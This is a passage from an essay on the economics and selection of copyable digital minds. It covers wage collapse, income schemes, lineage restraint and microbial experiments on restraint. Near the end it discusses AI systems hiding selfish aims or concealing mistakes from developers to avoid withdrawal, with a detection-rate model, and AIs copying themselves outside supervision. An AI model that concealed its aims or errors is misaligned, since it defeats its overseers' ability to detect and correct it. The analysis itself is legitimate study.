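This could happen well before a 400-fold increase in copies. The $1 rent in the example assumes that machines are available at cost. If machines are scarce and many capable minds want to run on them, those minds will bid up the rent, and the machines' owners will collect most of the $20 from the start. Shulman, for example, points out that chipmakers could charge far more for chips that did valuable work. A lineage with a rare skill might do better by limiting its copies, but then it wouldn't be copying freely.

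A mind that owns its machine keeps the rent it would otherwise pay. On Econlib (2011), the economist Bryan Caplan, who had been arguing with Hanson about future living standards, summed up their agreement as "Simon for people, Malthus for robots". (Julian Simon was an economist who thought growing populations make people richer.) Caplan expected wages to fall to subsistence for both humans and robots, but expected humans to live well on their land, their capital and their vast numbers of robots.

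The slogan divides the two groups wrongly, since a digital mind can own shares and many humans own almost nothing except their ability to work. One of Caplan's readers objected that land rents would become exorbitant for anyone who didn't already own land. In Epoch AI's description of how that might happen, food would become expensive as computers took over farmland, and a person's work might no longer pay for enough to eat. In Malthus's time, starvation held wages up by reducing the number of workers. It wouldn't do so here, because machines that needed less energy could go on doing the work.

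The share of income that goes to owners depends on how far computing grows. Restrepo quotes an estimate of 10^54 operations a second as a long-run possibility, compared with 10^15 to 10^18 for a human brain. All living people together would then supply less than one part in 10^26 of the economy's computing power, and labour's share of income would be about that small even if no wage had fallen.

In 1994, Hanson therefore advised people to own a bit of everything before uploads arrive. In his scenario, the copies repay their loans to the firms that lent the money, and people who hold shares in those firms can stop working and still get richer. He preferred a tax to a ban, and the tax would compensate people who still lost out. But he pointed out that if wealth is counted per copy, the poor would be paying this tax to the relatively rich.

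### A guaranteed income for every copy

Taxing owners to support the copies seems fairer, but if nobody limits copying, Bostrom is right that a guaranteed minimum income for uploads would quickly go bankrupt. Suppose every mind receives at least its hardware rent. A new copy then costs its lineage nothing, even if it never works. If the programme starts at 1% of the economy's output, and the number of minds doubles every month while output doubles every year, the bill exceeds total output in just over seven months.

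A smaller payment can fail too. In the example of the lawyers, rent is $1 an hour and the wage falls with the square root of their number. Suppose a government pays every copy 50 cents an hour. A copy can now get by on a wage of 50 cents, so copying continues until there are 1,600 copies for each original worker instead of 400. Those 1,600 earn $800 an hour between them, and the owners of capital earn another $800. The programme also costs $800, so the government has to tax away everything the owners earn. The copies are no better off than they were without it, because all the money goes on running more of them.

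Some kinds of support could still work. *Superintelligence 17*, a reading group's summary of part of Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, gives his later version of the argument, in which the population tends to grow to the limit of its resources if new minds draw on a common pool, but this can be avoided if parents have to provide for their offspring themselves. That rule would protect the pool but not wages, because the lawyer's copies live on loans and earnings rather than on the pool.

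A reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 18*, the group's next instalment, proposed paying each family of copies the same basic income, whether it had one member or a billion. Making another copy would then not increase the payment. But copies diverge, and if a branch that had become different enough could register as a new family, families would gain by splitting up. Somebody would also have to decide how much difference was enough. Another suggestion in the discussion was to let branches break away only at set times.

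## Can a lineage do better by copying less?

Hanson expected the uploads most eager to copy themselves to become more numerous for a while, then fall behind in both wealth and numbers. A lineage has to buy its copies, so in the long run it can grow only as fast as its wealth, and a copy that can't earn its rent loses money. He expected the most reluctant uploads to lose ground too, because they pass up copies that would earn more than they cost. He therefore expected uploads to give up only the "frills" that did not pay for themselves in productivity, rather than become as poor as possible.

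Copying heavily can ruin a lineage even when each copy is profitable on average. For example, money spent on new copies might come back threefold in a good year and vanish in a bad one, with good and bad years equally likely. Each dollar then returns $1.50 on average. A lineage that spends nothing on copies doesn't grow. If it spends a quarter of its wealth each year, it grows by half in a good year and shrinks by a quarter in a bad one, which compounds to about 6% growth a year over the long run. If it spends half, a good year doubles its wealth and a bad year halves it, so it doesn't grow over the long run. If it spends more than half, it shrinks over the long run, and if it spends everything, the first bad year wipes it out.

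This caution applies only to risks that hit all the copies at once. If a thousand copies each try a separate venture with the same odds, about 500 go broke every year, but the lineage grows by nearly 50%. Hanson expected selection to favour minds that accept this gamble. An upload that sees eviction from its hardware as no worse than forgetting a drunken party will take it, while one that sees eviction as death may refuse.

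In a footnote, Hanson suggested that selection would produce minds that value short-term returns roughly by their logarithm, so that halving their wealth hurts as much as doubling it helps. A lineage with this attitude would stake a quarter in the first example. Hanson (1997), in *Evolved Preferences*, reported a similar result from the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley. In their analysis, asexual reproduction selects for investors who value wealth by its logarithm, are as patient as possible and hold beliefs close to the truth.

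The correction may come too late, though, because the eager copiers might outvote everybody else while they are numerous, or occupy machines that they later refuse to give up. The forecast also holds only if bankrupt copies stop running. If creditors can't evict them, or a government keeps paying their rent, over-copying harms the lineage much less.

### Eggs

Hardin's example of birds that lay too many eggs came from the ornithologist David Lack. In *The significance of clutch-size*, Lack (1947) argued that selection among individuals would normally outweigh selection among populations, so each bird should lay the number of eggs that leaves it with the most fledged young. In species that feed their chicks in the nest, the main limit is how much food the parents can bring. Many biologists of the time thought instead that birds laid few enough eggs to keep the population from exhausting its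 food, according to *Clutch Size* (Godfray, Partridge and Harvey, 1991).

If each chick's chance of survival fell by ten percentage points for every egg in the nest, two eggs would leave 1.6 survivors on average, five would leave 2.5, and eight would leave 1.6 again. To test whether the usual clutch size is the most productive, researchers add or remove young and see how the brood and the parents fare. Godfray and colleagues report that in most of these experiments on birds, the usual clutch is either the most productive size or a little smaller.

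The shortfall probably arises because Lack's rule maximises the yield of one brood, while a parent worn out by a large brood may not survive the winter or may breed less well the next year. A large brood can also harm the young. When Hodges, Bowers and colleagues induced house wrens to lay extra eggs, the nestlings were lighter and a smaller proportion of them fledged, but the birds still reared more young in their first brood than other wrens did.

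A lineage faces a similar choice if it can train ten copies well or start twenty with little training and heavy debts. Digital minds would probably favour early copying more than birds do. In a growing population, early offspring have an advantage that Godfray and colleagues compare to compound interest, and a population of digital minds might grow very fast.

Lack's findings on birds don't support the hope that copying less will keep incomes up. Each pair lays the number of eggs that leaves the most surviving young, and this doesn't stop the population from growing until food runs short.

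### How patient should a lineage be?

A lineage can also put off copying in order to save. Hanson relied on a model of saving when he claimed in 1994 that values evolve towards the largest sustainable population. Hansson and Stuart built that model in *Malthusian Selection of Preferences* (1990) to find which preferences survive in a steadily growing economy where population size depends on people's choices. In equilibrium, everyone has the preferences that leave the most descendants, given the available resources, and the population is the largest the environment can sustain.

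These people are nonetheless careful savers who give future generations the same weight as their own. They follow what economists call the golden rule, which is to save at the rate that gives the highest steady level of consumption across generations (Collins 2013, *Natural selection and saving*). Saving too little leaves the next generation with few tools, while saving too much means that most output goes to maintaining tools. In a textbook economy where half of all income goes to capital, the golden rule is to save half. Saving either a quarter or three-quarters leaves 25% less to consume.

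Actual people don't fit this well. Collins notes that savings rates in rich Western countries are well below the golden rule rate, and suggests that an explanation would have to include other factors, such as risks that affect everyone at once.

In Rogers, *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection* (1994), the other model of patience that Hanson cited, people reproduce sexually. A mother can use some resources now or save them for her daughter, who will receive them at the age her mother is today. The resources help whoever gets them to survive. Rogers assumed that human patience had already evolved to the point where no mutation could improve on it. Because a daughter shares only half of her mother's genes, saving pays in evolutionary terms only if the resources at least double within a generation. The interest rate at which the mother gains nothing by saving more or less is

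i = (ln 2) / T + ρ

where T is the length of a generation and ρ is the growth rate of the population. Growth matters because a descendant born later makes up a smaller fraction of a larger population. With a generation of 28.9 years and almost no growth, which Rogers thought typical of most of human history, the rate is 2.4% a year. He considered this reasonably close to real long-term interest rates.

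Robson and Szentes (2008), in a comment also titled *Evolution of Time Preference by Natural Selection*, argued that Rogers's prediction doesn't follow. A 20-year-old mother could save for her newborn daughter for 20 years, and a 30-year-old mother for 30 years. No single interest rate can make both indifferent. Rogers had also treated all offspring as equally valuable, although those who inherit more are more likely to survive. Robson and Szentes still credited him with the basic insight that selection shapes patience through the value of descendants, and their own model keeps the penalty for sharing only half of one's genes.

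That penalty disappears for exact copies. Rogers pointed out that the first term of his formula drops out if offspring are genetically identical to their parents, and the interest rate then equals the population's growth rate. Hansson and Stuart had assumed identical offspring, which Rogers called unrealistic, but the assumption is a reasonable starting point for digital minds.

The shorter formula gives a rough test of when a lineage gains by delaying copying. If the population doubles every year, a lineage that gives up one copy today must get more than two in return a year from now, or it loses share. If the population has stopped growing, any return above one copy is enough, however long it takes. Exact copies should therefore be more patient than human parents when the population isn't growing, but should have little patience when it is growing fast.

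### Families that keep their numbers down

A lineage may also gain from making fewer copies because each extra copy lowers the pay of the others. Suppose one lineage has a skill nobody else has. With N copies at work, each earns $100 − N an hour and costs $20 an hour to run. If the lineage makes 80 copies, the wage is $20 and nothing is left after running costs. If it stops at 40, the wage is $60 and the lineage clears $40 on each copy, or $1,600 an hour in total. That is the most it can get, since 39 or 41 copies would clear $1,599.

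But a member of the family can gain by making a 41st copy. The wage drops to $59, so the member and its new copy clear $78 between them, compared with the $40 the member cleared alone. The other 39 copies lose $1 each. Hardin's herdsmen have the same incentive to add another animal to the pasture. If every member of the family acts on this incentive, the family ends up with about 80 copies and no surplus.

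Hanson saw this problem in 1994. Training an upload for a new trade might be expensive, so a family of copies would want to charge well above running costs until it had recovered what it spent on training. He thought some families might formally centralise decisions about copying, so that members could no longer choose to copy themselves, while in others informal pressure would be enough.

Shulman described a family that would hardly need such rules. He called it a superorganism, a group of related emulations whose members will sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. He thought some people already have suitable values. A soldier willing to die for her country might be willing to do so repeatedly if other copies took up her projects. Others believe that deletion matters little if a nearly identical copy carries on. A superorganism could test a saved mind thoroughly, start many copies from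 it, and replace each one before its experiences changed its loyalties.

Such a group could be very productive. It could save a worker at its most alert, start a fresh copy for each short task and delete it afterwards. It could also try different teaching methods on thousands or millions of copies and keep only the best results. But these experiments cost money, and Shulman argued that if an improved worker copied itself as much as it could, wages would fall to subsistence and the group would capture little of the value it had created. Patents might help, but people would be strongly tempted to pirate a skilled mind. Members who share stable aims can limit their numbers to maximize the group's profit without going to court.

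The members don't necessarily benefit from the profit. A wage of $60 doesn't mean each copy lives on $60, because the group may spend the surplus on more experiments, and the copies that earned it may exist for only an hour. The group also has to guard its saved minds against theft. Hanson warned that an upload who lost even one copy to pirates might end up with millions of illicit ones. In the example, thieves who stole one saved mind could start a second family with the same skill.

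### What rivals do to the surplus

A second family, whether pirates or honest competitors, makes holding back less profitable. If one family has q copies, the other does best with (80 − q)/2 copies. Both are doing their best only when each has 80/3, or about 27. Together they then have about 53 copies, and the wage falls to about $47. The same reasoning applies to any number of equally able families.

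| Families | Copies in each | Copies in all | Wage per hour | Surplus per family per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 | $60 | $1,600 |
| 2 | about 27 | about 53 | about $47 | about $711 |
| 3 | 20 | 60 | $40 | $400 |
| 9 | 8 | 72 | $28 | $64 |

Two families could do better by agreeing to stop at 20 copies each, which would give each a profit of $800 an hour. But if one then went up to 30, its profit would rise to $900 and the other's would fall to $600. Shulman thought superorganisms might be able to police treaties with each other, but without some such arrangement, each family has a reason to cheat. A rival that wants more copies and doesn't care about profit does even more harm. As long as the others have fewer than 80 copies in total, it can keep adding its own until the wage falls to $20 and nobody has a surplus.

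Families that care about profit will stop entering the trade once the surplus no longer covers the cost of training. If training loan repayments are $60 an hour, nine families can afford them. A tenth would reduce each family's surplus to about $53, so it stays out. The wage then remains at $28, but almost all of the surplus goes to the lenders.

An advantage in ability protects a family better. Suppose that every rival needs two hours for work that a member of the family does in one. Rivals then earn half the wage for each hour, so with running costs of $20 an hour, they profit only if the wage is above $40. The family can make 60 copies, keep the wage at $40 and earn a profit of $1,200 an hour until a rival matches its ability. That is more copies than it would make without rivals, but still far fewer than 80.

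Whether copying less slows a lineage's growth also depends on how it uses the surplus. The family with 40 copies and a surplus of $1,600 an hour could pay to train for another trade and make new copies to work in it. It would then outgrow a family that had put 80 copies into the first trade and made no profit. Selection preserves this habit, but it does little to limit the number of digital minds, because the lineage adds copies in other trades instead.

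The family might instead spend some of the money on leisure or art that doesn't help its members work. This is restraint in the strict sense, because it slows the family's growth. Suppose two equally rich families both earn 100% a year on what they reinvest. One reinvests all its income, and the other spends a tenth of its own on leisure and art and reinvests the rest. If they reinvest continuously, the first is ten times as rich as the second after 23 years. If they reinvest once a year, at the end of the year, this takes about 45 years. The argument that voluntary restraint can't last is about families like the second, and it depends on their copies continuing to inherit the taste for leisure and art while their rivals' copies continue to lack it.

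## Does selection act on minds that are copied exactly?

A taste for leisure and art can die out in this way only if natural selection acts on software. *The Selfish Machine?*, by the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich, discusses three conditions for natural selection that the geneticist Richard Lewontin set out in 1970. Individuals must differ, the differences must affect how fast the individuals multiply, and offspring must resemble their parents.

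These conditions closely match premises 1 to 3 of the argument about copying, and emulations seem to meet them. The objection is that exact copying is too faithful to produce new variation. In nature, offspring differ slightly from their parents, so selection always has new differences to act on.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, made this objection in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007). He was answering Perry Metzger, who had compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. Metzger thought that limited resources and competitors able to pass on their characteristics were enough to produce selection. Yudkowsky asked how much selection they would produce, and used an equation named after George Price:

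change in the average trait = covariance(relative growth, trait)

Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together. It is zero if everybody has the same trait, if everybody grows at the same rate, or if the trait is unrelated to growth. This simple form of the equation applies when offspring inherit the trait faithfully. If they don't, it needs a correction term for the average change from parent to offspring, which for digital minds is value drift.

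In the earlier example, free copiers double every month and everybody else doubles every year. When free copiers are 1% of all minds, the equation predicts that their share will rise by 0.9 percentage points over the next month. At 50% it rises by 15 points, and at 99% by only half a point, because hardly anybody is left to displace. In a 2004 exchange with Metzger, Yudkowsky wrote that natural selection depends on variation and "uses it up". Metzger (2004) replied, under the heading *Darwinian dynamics unlikely to apply to superintelligence*, that he saw billions of species instead. But those species exist because mutation keeps replacing the variation that selection removes, and exact copying produces no new variation.

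### Sorting old types and making new ones

Yudkowsky's main example was a tiny machine that builds copies of itself. Its designers could encrypt the building instructions so that changing a single bit would scramble all of them. An assembly fault might still pass from machine to machine without altering the instructions. He imagined a fault that let a machine copy itself every 999.99999 seconds instead of every 1,000. The ratio of faulty to normal machines would take 100 million generations to double, or about 3,200 years of non-stop copying. The machines would use up all the atoms in the observable universe in fewer than 300 generations.

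He concluded that evolution can build complex adaptations only if several conditions hold together for many generations: large differences in traits and in reproduction, a lasting link between the two, very accurate inheritance over long periods, and frequent births that replace much of the population. In living things, a gene with a 3% advantage takes 768 generations to spread. Selection can add a second gene that depends on the first only after the first has spread.

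Metzger had disputed most of these conditions three years earlier. He thought that a little variation at the start was enough, that slight advantages would compound, and that future minds would design their descendants instead of waiting for lucky mutations. He also pointed to Russian experiments in domesticating wild animals, which produced striking changes within about a dozen generations.

But the argument about copying only requires one existing type of mind to outgrow another, which can happen without complex adaptations. A comment under Yudkowsky's post gave the example of self-copying machines that have a circuit to stop them. If a single machine lost the use of that circuit and passed on the defect, its descendants could multiply without limit. This would take only one step of selection.

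Exact copying speeds up this kind of sorting. If a new mind took its attitude to copying from its original only six times in ten, and otherwise from a mind picked at random, the free copiers' gain at the halfway mark would be 9 points instead of 15. Human families are more like this. The gap in growth rates between a mind that copies monthly and one that copies yearly is also far larger than the one part in 100 million in Yudkowsky's example.

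But if copying is exact, sorting can only favor minds that already exist. Hanson thought that once the uploads willing to work for the lowest pay had become dominant, values could evolve only as fast as individual minds changed with age or adjusted to extreme conditions.

The make-up of the first group of minds therefore matters a great deal. Suppose that one person in a thousand would copy freely and work for just enough to cover their running costs. A company that scanned 100 people at random would have about a 10% chance of including such a person. If it scanned 10,000, it would almost certainly include several. Hanson thought that copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost every kind of job if scanning stayed expensive or the first uploads ran very fast. If those few dozen all disliked copying, there would be little variation for selection to act on.

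Bostrom did not think anybody could count on this. He saw no practical and ethical way to remove from the population the people who would copy themselves freely. For example, after he announced his paper on the SL4 mailing list in 2004, a member named Sebastian Hagen wrote that becoming an "All-Work-And-No-Fun" mind might be among the first things he did after uploading. Michael Wilson (2004) quoted this in his reply, *The Future of Human Evolution*. Hagen's cheerfulness alarmed Wilson, who took it as a reason to want a singleton.

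Bostrom's answer is convincing for emulations if many different people can upload. It is weaker for AIs, which need not start from a varied population. A developer with no rivals could in principle copy every digital mind from a single AI that was content with few copies. Premise 1 would then fail, at least until something made the copies differ.

### Can a lineage keep its aims?

Hardin, who had called conscience self-eliminating in 1968, later argued that even a perfectly uniform population could not stay unselfish. In *Discriminating Altruisms* (Hardin 1982), he imagined a species in which every animal put others before itself. Random mutation would eventually produce a more selfish animal. It would gain more from the altruists than they gained from each other, so its descendants would become the normal type and altruists would survive only as rarities. Hardin wrote that this conclusion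 needed just one empirical fact, that mutation is inevitable.

A programmer can almost entirely prevent faulty copies from running. Bostrom suggested checking several times that a copy matches its original before running it. If each check missed one faulty copy in a million, and the checks failed independently, three checks would let through one faulty copy in 10^18. Growing from one mind through 45 doublings takes about 3.5 × 10^13 copies, so even if every first attempt at a copy were faulty, the lineage would probably never run a faulty one. Even if it did, most random faults would damage a mind rather than make it keen to multiply.

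Bostrom thought that even minds copied exactly would come to differ, because minds learn, grow up and pick up ideas from each other. They might also add new mental abilities, or buy modules from other minds and combine them in untested ways. Any of these changes could turn a restrained mind into one that copies freely. He doubted that a society could prevent this without banning experiments, enhancement and social change, and he thought such a "fossilized" world undesirable in itself.

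Exact copies may try to become different from each other. Hanson cited a claim that identical twins who grow up together differ more than those who grow up apart. He expected a mind with a million copies to try even harder to be distinctive, including in its values.

*Deconfusing 'AI' and 'evolution'* extends the point about learning by arguing that nobody could fix in advance how a fully autonomous AI's code would function, because the AI would constantly exchange inputs and outputs with a noisy world. That is a good reason to expect surprising behaviour, but such behaviour doesn't always mean that the AI's aims have changed. For example, nobody can predict every move of a strong chess program, but all its moves still serve to win the game.

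A lineage could also guard against drift. In a footnote, Bostrom proposed safety pacts, in which a mind gives trusted others the power to undo changes that it would not have approved beforehand. An upload could make a copy of itself to oversee the changes and reverse them within a set time. Shulman's superorganisms go further by replacing copies before their loyalties change. But a lineage that keeps restarting from an old saved state loses what its copies have learned, unless it can transfer the knowledge without the change in values. In a fast-changing economy, that loss could slow its growth.

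These precautions have to work very well in a large lineage. Suppose that a lineage has a million minds, and each has a one in 10,000 chance per year of becoming a free copier. Even if overseers catch 99% of the roughly 100 converts each year before they copy themselves, about one a year will still copy itself. In the monthly example, one free copier in a million minds needed only 22 months to multiply enough to match the rest in number. The lineage can stop this by controlling its members' access to hardware, but its restraint would then rest partly on enforcement against members who have changed their minds.

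Free copiers can also drift toward restraint. Bostrom wrote that if some minds lose the values he wanted to preserve, at least as many must acquire them to compensate. But because free copiers multiply faster, an equal exchange of converts isn't enough to maintain the restrained share. In the monthly example, if 1% of free copiers gave up free copying every month and no restrained mind ever took it up, restrained minds would settle at about 2% of the population. Nearly all of them would be recent converts or copies of recent converts. A small group of free copiers would still spread unless about 47% of them gave up free copying every month.

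So accurate copying answers Hardin's argument from mutation but gives restraint only limited protection. It can preserve a restrained lineage's values, but it preserves the free copiers' values just as well. Once free copiers are established, they will outnumber the restrained lineage because they grow faster.

Hardin thought that some forms of altruism could last because they discriminate. In one species of cricket, the mother lets her young eat her, but only her own young, who carry her genes. Similarly, when families of copies limit their numbers to keep up the family's profit, their sacrifices benefit minds with the same values. Restraint that keeps wages up for everybody doesn't discriminate, because it would also help the lineages that copy freely. It resembles Yudkowsky's example of a "Frodo gene", which saves a whole species from extinction but doesn't become more common, because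 it helps animals without the gene just as much.

### Who does the selecting?

The investors whom Hanson expected to seek out pliable minds could also alter them. In a later passage, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The next step in evolution?* (2010), Hanson describes investors making trillions of copies of a few dozen suitable people, then choosing among trillions of ways to adjust each one. The successful minds would work long hours for near-subsistence wages and accept death and a high failure rate in training. Hanson thought some would really come to prefer this life, but most would at first manage it through "strong delusory self-control".

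In 1994 he also considered cruder methods, such as the equivalent of mind-altering drugs or even torture, with experimenters restarting from the same saved mind each time. He did not advocate this, and he suspected that ordinary people already varied enough to make it unnecessary. But exact copying can speed up change once somebody directs it. An experimenter can start two copies from one state, adjust one and compare the results, a much cleaner test than any animal breeder can run. If each round found an adjustment that lowered the wage a mind would accept by 5%, fourteen rounds would cut it by about half.

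Investors who fund copying want to be repaid, so they may select a capable mind with little interest in having copies over an eager but mediocre one. The capable mind still has to agree to be copied, or be unable to refuse.

Developers and their customers do most of the selecting among AIs. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks 2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that their choices will produce dangerous systems. He says that natural selection acts wherever things compete and vary, and that species that behave selfishly towards other species usually have an advantage. According to Boudry and Friederich, he expects companies and governments to adopt whichever AI agents are most effective against their rivals. These agents would tend to deceive, seek power and have weak moral constraints, and competition would also push people to hand more decisions over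 to them.

In his lecture slides, *Introduction to ML Safety* (2024), Hendrycks lists modification and imitation alongside exact copying as ways AIs inherit traits. Developers adapt an existing model, or train a new one from scratch with an old design and old data, and AIs may learn behaviour from each other. He also gives several reasons to expect many different AIs, including that relying on one agent for everything is inefficient and creates a single point of failure. New models would therefore supply the variation that exact copies lack.

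"Selfish" has an unusually broad meaning in this argument. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a survey that draws heavily on Hendrycks's paper, applies it to any trait that expands AIs' influence at the expense of humans. An AI that helps people build a smarter but less understandable successor counts as selfish, whatever its aim. Boudry and Friederich use the word more narrowly, for an agent that has its own survival, and perhaps its reproduction, as an unconditional goal. Competition could easily favour the broad kind of selfishness without producing the narrow kind.

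Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's three conditions. They object that Hendrycks uses this minimal definition to show that natural selection applies to AI, but draws his conclusions from a narrower kind, the blind selection that operates in the wild. Dogs also vary, inherit traits and reproduce at different rates, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because people chose the parents and often killed dogs that attacked humans. Biologists usually consider a species domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it regains that control. Boudry and Friederich regard AI systems as domesticated by this test.

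They don't equate domesticated with safe. People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army could do the same with AI. They also concede that developers don't fully understand their systems, but breeders worked for centuries without knowing about DNA. Breeding sometimes produced harmful crops, such as poisonous varieties of potato.

Hendrycks expects competition to overwhelm the breeders' good intentions. Boudry and Friederich reply that airliners and nuclear reactors became safer in competitive industries because regulators, courts and customers punished accidents. Their reply is fair about accidents but less reassuring about copying. Passengers will pay for a safe flight, but a digital lawyer's customer wants good, cheap contracts and has no reason to pay more for a lineage that limits its numbers, since other people bear the lower wages that copying causes.

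Another dispute is about deception. An AI that understood how developers were choosing might hide its selfish aims until they had released it. Boudry and Friederich reply that an AI would already have to be selfish to do this, so the argument risks being circular. They add that the process would be Darwinian only if selfishness built up over many generations without the developers noticing. This is right about evolution that builds new traits, but sorting existing traits doesn't require that buildup. If a few systems acquired selfish aims by accident, screening could remove those that hid them badly and leave those that hid them well.

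Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023) criticizes Hendrycks for reaching extreme conclusions without a formal model, although biology and economics have many suitable ones. Even a simple model helps locate the disagreement. Suppose that an AI system that conceals its mistakes looks better than its rivals and gains 10% more copies in each round, but developers withdraw every such system they detect. Concealment then spreads if they detect fewer than one in eleven of these systems in each round, and declines if they detect more. If concealment doubled the number of copies, developers would have to detect half of them to stop it spreading. Hendrycks's conclusion follows if competition makes the reward large or the inspection poor, and Boudry and Friederich's follows if inspection keeps up, but neither side measures the reward or the detection rate.

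Boudry and Friederich would expect the kind of selection that Hendrycks fears if control broke down and AIs copied themselves without supervision, as computer viruses do, while competing for money and computing time. The AIs would also have to vary. Boudry and Friederich think very intelligent AIs might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. But if each lineage planned separately, the lineages would still compete with each other.

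Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) restates the case for domestication and the warning about AIs that reproduce without human supervision. It also reports a new paper on the subject, published in *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* by three researchers in evolutionary biology and AI.

### Who decides how many copies run today?

Boudry and Friederich, using GPT-4 as their example, argue that humans fully control which AI systems get developed, approved and released. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself with small variations and competing in the wild. How many copies of a released model run at once is decided separately. If a company keeps the model on its own servers, it sets the limits, and within them the number depends mostly on customer demand. If the developer publishes the model's files, anybody with suitable hardware can run it. Some AI agents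 can start other agents to share out a task, but normally within permissions and a budget that people have set.

A model's own attitude to copying, if it has one, has little direct effect on how many copies run. In Price's equation, the covariance between that attitude and growth in the number of copies is close to zero, so selection hardly acts on it. Selection acts on whatever makes customers want the model, such as ability, price and obedience.

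A docile AI with no wish for copies could still multiply. Its own restraint would make no difference, because its owner would decide whether to copy it. Livestock multiplied in a similar way. According to Boudry and Friederich, humans and their livestock make up more than 96% of the total mass of mammals. Farmers bred cattle and pigs in such numbers because people wanted meat and milk, not because the animals were unusually keen to reproduce or escaped from farmers.

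The argument about restraint then applies to owners instead of minds. A developer might refuse to run profitable copies to protect wages or the copies' welfare, but a less scrupulous competitor could take its customers and reinvest the profits. Owners don't pass on their values exactly, since companies change managers and copy each other's methods. Yudkowsky thought corporations evolve very little for this reason. But a company doesn't need to inherit a desire to grow if investors keep demanding growth and customers keep paying for it.

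## Does restraint survive in experiments with microbes, programs and AI agents?

Nobody can yet watch lineages of digital minds compete, but biologists have argued since the 1960s about whether restraint can survive among animals. Some have tested this in viruses and bacteria, which go through many generations in a few weeks.

In 1962 the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards argued that animals limit their own breeding for the good of the group. On this view, a flock that breeds too fast runs out of food, and flocks that hold back survive to take its place. David Lack's work on clutch size pointed the other way. He and the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Williams replied that cheats would spread inside each flock, an argument with the same form as Hardin's about conscience. A bird that bred as fast as it could would eat the food its restrained neighbours left, and its young would outnumber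 theirs.

Both effects can happen at once. Suppose one flock has 90 restrained birds and 10 cheats, and another has 10 restrained birds and 90 cheats. Cheats leave 10% more young than restrained birds in the same flock, but the mostly restrained flock has plenty of food and grows about fivefold, while the other roughly doubles. After one round, the first flock has 450 restrained birds and 55 cheats, and the second has 20 restrained birds and 198 cheats. Restrained birds now make up a smaller share of each flock, but their share of all birds has risen from 50% to 65%.

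This gain won't last if the flocks never change members, because cheats keep gaining inside the better flock until it is as badly off as the other. It won't appear at all if birds join large flocks at random, since every flock then has about the same mix. Restraint survives in this example only if new flocks keep forming and restrained birds mostly end up together. An experimenter can test this by controlling who mixes with whom.

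### Viruses and bacteria in small wells

In a 2006 *Nature* paper, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues tested whether restraint survives in T4, a virus that kills the bacterium *E. coli*. They grew the two together in 192 small wells, and a robot moved samples between neighbouring wells in some populations and between any two wells in others. Restrained strains, which infected bacteria less readily and did them less harm, did well when migration was local, but faster and deadlier strains won when it was unrestricted.

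A virus that kills quickly soon uses up the bacteria in its own well. If it can spread only to neighbouring wells, its relatives may have already killed the bacteria there, and it then dies out. If it can spread to any well, it reaches fresh bacteria in time. The review *The adaptive evolution of virulence* reports that, in theoretical models, restricted movement generally favours milder parasites.

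*Unrestricted migration favours virulent pathogens in experimental metapopulations* (Eshelman, Vouk and colleagues, 2010) reports that mutations at a single place in the virus's genes were enough to produce the greedy behaviour. The greedy strains competed better but produced fewer viruses, because they wiped out their hosts. As with the self-copying machine that loses its off switch, it took only one step of selection to ruin a shared supply.

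Nahum, Harding and Kerr (2011), in *Evolution of Restraint in a Structured Rock–Paper–Scissors Community*, show why with a standard model of predators and prey. If prey multiply at rate β, predators die at rate δ, and λ measures how fast predators attack, the two populations settle at

prey = δ / λ and predators = β / λ

A predator that attacks twice as fast ends up half as numerous. It also leaves half as many prey, too few to sustain a slower predator, which starves if the two share a territory. Similarly, uploads who will work for very little can push wages too low for those who need more.

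In their main experiment, Nahum and colleagues used three strains of *E. coli* that beat one another in a circle, as in rock-paper-scissors. A toxin-making strain killed a sensitive strain, the sensitive strain outgrew a resistant one, and the resistant strain outgrew the toxin-maker. Every 12 hours the researchers moved a little of each culture to a well of fresh food, and each well had a one-in-three chance of receiving bacteria from another. After 36 transfers, or 18 days, they tested how well resistant bacteria competed against their own ancestors.

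The resistant strain stayed most restrained when all three strains were present and migration was local. A patch of fast-growing resistant bacteria soon displaced the toxin-makers next to it. But the toxin-makers had been keeping the sensitive strain away, so once they were gone, it moved in and replaced the resistant bacteria.

Restraint required both rival strains and local migration. When the resistant strain lived alone, it evolved faster growth even though migration was local, because growing fast didn't put a patch at a disadvantage. It also evolved faster growth when all three strains were present but could migrate anywhere. In a computer simulation, shuffling the wells that held only resistant bacteria was enough to undo the restraint. Dividing a population therefore isn't enough to protect restraint unless fast-growing patches also do worse than restrained ones.

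An engineered virus in *Evolutionary principles and synthetic biology* shows that the success of a sacrifice depends heavily on who benefits. The virus made an enzyme that helped it infect bacteria that have a protective coat, though making the enzyme slowed its own growth somewhat. It multiplied more than an ordinary virus when researchers grew the two separately, but the ordinary virus outcompeted it when they were grown together, because the ordinary virus could use the enzyme without making it.

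### Sterile workers and egg police

Worker ants, bees and wasps show more restraint than any virus, since most of them have few young or none. In many species a worker can have sons without mating, because its unfertilised eggs develop into males. Other workers often stop this by removing the eggs or attacking workers whose ovaries have started to develop. Biologists call this worker policing.

*Conflict over Male Parentage in Social Insects* sets out two explanations for why workers destroy each other's eggs, which is called policing. One is based on relatedness and the other on efficiency. On the relatedness explanation, policing helps a worker spread its own genes if it shares more of them with the queen's sons than with other workers' sons. A worker shares a quarter of its genes with the queen's sons. If the queen mated only once, it shares three-eighths with another worker's sons, so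 it gains nothing by replacing them with the queen's. If the queen mated with many males, most workers are half-sisters, and a worker shares only about an eighth of its genes with a half-sister's sons, so it gains by policing.

One explanation for why insect colonies police egg-laying by workers is that workers busy laying eggs do less for the colony. *Policing Relative Conflicts of Interest in Social Insects* (2004) summarises evidence that this loss of efficiency is an important reason for policing and that relatedness alone doesn't explain it.

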